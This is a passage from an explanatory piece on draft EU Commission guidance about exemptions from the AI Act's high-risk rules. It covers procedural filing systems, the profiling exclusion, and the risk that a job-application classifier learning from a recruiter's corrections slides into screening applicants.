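The exemptions are for systems that don't materially influence a decision, for instance because they perform a "narrow procedural task". In an example about visa files, the Commission allows automatic filing into fixed folders only if the system doesn't rank, filter out or hide documents. A system isn't exempt just because a person makes the final choice. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between a harmless mail sorter and a separate program that scores applicants, because the Commission would assess the two together.

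If Maya archives several applications from people without a degree, a classifier that learns from her corrections could start archiving similar ones. It would then be screening applications it was meant only to file. The safest course is to turn off learning for job applications, or at least to prevent learned preferences from hiding any.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. It can't use an exemption if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their behaviour, interests or preferences. The Commission applies this rule to systems that evaluate recruiters as well as applicants. A classifier for job applications that learns each recruiter's preferences might therefore lose its exemption, but the draft doesn't discuss that case.
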